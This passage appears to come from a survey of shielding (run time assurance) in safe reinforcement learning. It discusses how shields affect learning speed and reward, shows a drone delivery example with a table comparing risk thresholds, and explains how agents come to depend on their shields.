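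In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents control a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor, and also decide how long to wait before the next control update. Longer waits are better because they require less communication. Without the shield and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for the cart and from 0.281 to 0.222 for the quadrotor. The experiment removed the shield and the penalty together, so it can't separate their effects.

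Shields can also slow learning. An agent that never enters unsafe states may learn less about its task, and a restrictive shield may prevent it from finding good policies. A post-shield may repeatedly replace the agent's exploratory actions with the same fallback. If the guards change during training, values that the agent learned under the old guards may no longer be correct. The standard proof that learning converges under a shield assumes fixed guards.

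*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) found that shielding, which control engineers call run time assurance, helped on-policy methods more than off-policy ones. It also found that the shields that helped learning most switch to a backup controller at the edge of a precomputed safe set.

### When guards lower the final return

A guard can only remove policies, so the best policy under a shield never earns more reward than the best policy without one. The two earn the same if the guards allow the best unshielded policy. In several experiments, though, shielded agents ended with more reward than unshielded ones, because training seldom finds the best policy.

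A second drone test in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows effects in both directions. The drone delivers a package between buildings, and at each step the wind blows it off course with a probability of 5%. Shields limited the risk of a crash within 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05:

| Shield | Learned path | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings | Lower than with some risk |
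| Risk up to 0.03 or 0.05 | Between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls | Highest |
| No risk | All the way around | Lower than with some risk |

The unshielded agent could have learned the path with the highest reward, but it settled on a riskier one. The two shields that allow some risk blocked the riskier path and left the highest-reward path open, while the strictest shield blocked both.

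The answer also depends on whether the return includes penalties for accidents. The drone loses reward when it crashes, so preventing crashes raises its return. Brorholt and colleagues penalized accidents in training but left those penalties out when they compared costs afterward. By this measure, the unshielded agents trained with low penalties had the lowest costs, but they also violated the safety rules. They could take risks that lowered their costs without being penalized in the comparison.

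When a shielded agent earns less reward, the designer should therefore check where the lost reward came from. If it came from unsafe behavior, the loss is unavoidable under the safety rule. If it came from harmless actions, the guards are stricter than necessary, and a more permissive shield could recover some of it. The agent may also earn less because its policy has not adapted to the guards, as when the designer adds the shield only after training.

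*FAITH* (2026), which learns a shield for systems with many variables, provides evidence for this last cause. When PPO trained without experiencing the shield's corrections, its return fell because it did not adapt to them. A new PPO agent trained from the start with a finished, fixed shield performed about as well as one that learned alongside its shield.

### Agents that rely on their shield

An agent that adapts to its shield may come to depend on it. If the shield replaces "faster" with braking and the vehicle's agent credits the result to "faster", the agent learns a policy that is correct with the shield but would make the vehicle crash without it. Masking also causes this problem, because the network's scores for forbidden actions never enter the gradient. Those scores may have any value after training, so a forbidden action may score highest once the mask is removed.

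*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* concludes that training with a shield always carries the risk that the agent will come to depend on it. *Safety Filtering While Training* points out that this dependence doesn't matter if the shield stays in place after training. It matters if the designer wants to remove the shield, for example after verifying the network. A verifier checks the actions the network itself chooses, so a network that relies on its shield is likely to fail verification.

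Penalties for interventions reduce the agent's dependence on the guard by teaching it to propose allowed actions. They do not guarantee that the agent will always do so, and if its policy has moved only to the edge of the allowed range, a small error can produce a disallowed action.

With a post-shield, the designer can measure how much the agent depends on the shield by counting how often it still intervenes after training. This doesn't work with a mask, because the agent cannot propose a forbidden action, so the designer has to switch the mask off in a simulator and record how often the network chooses forbidden actions.
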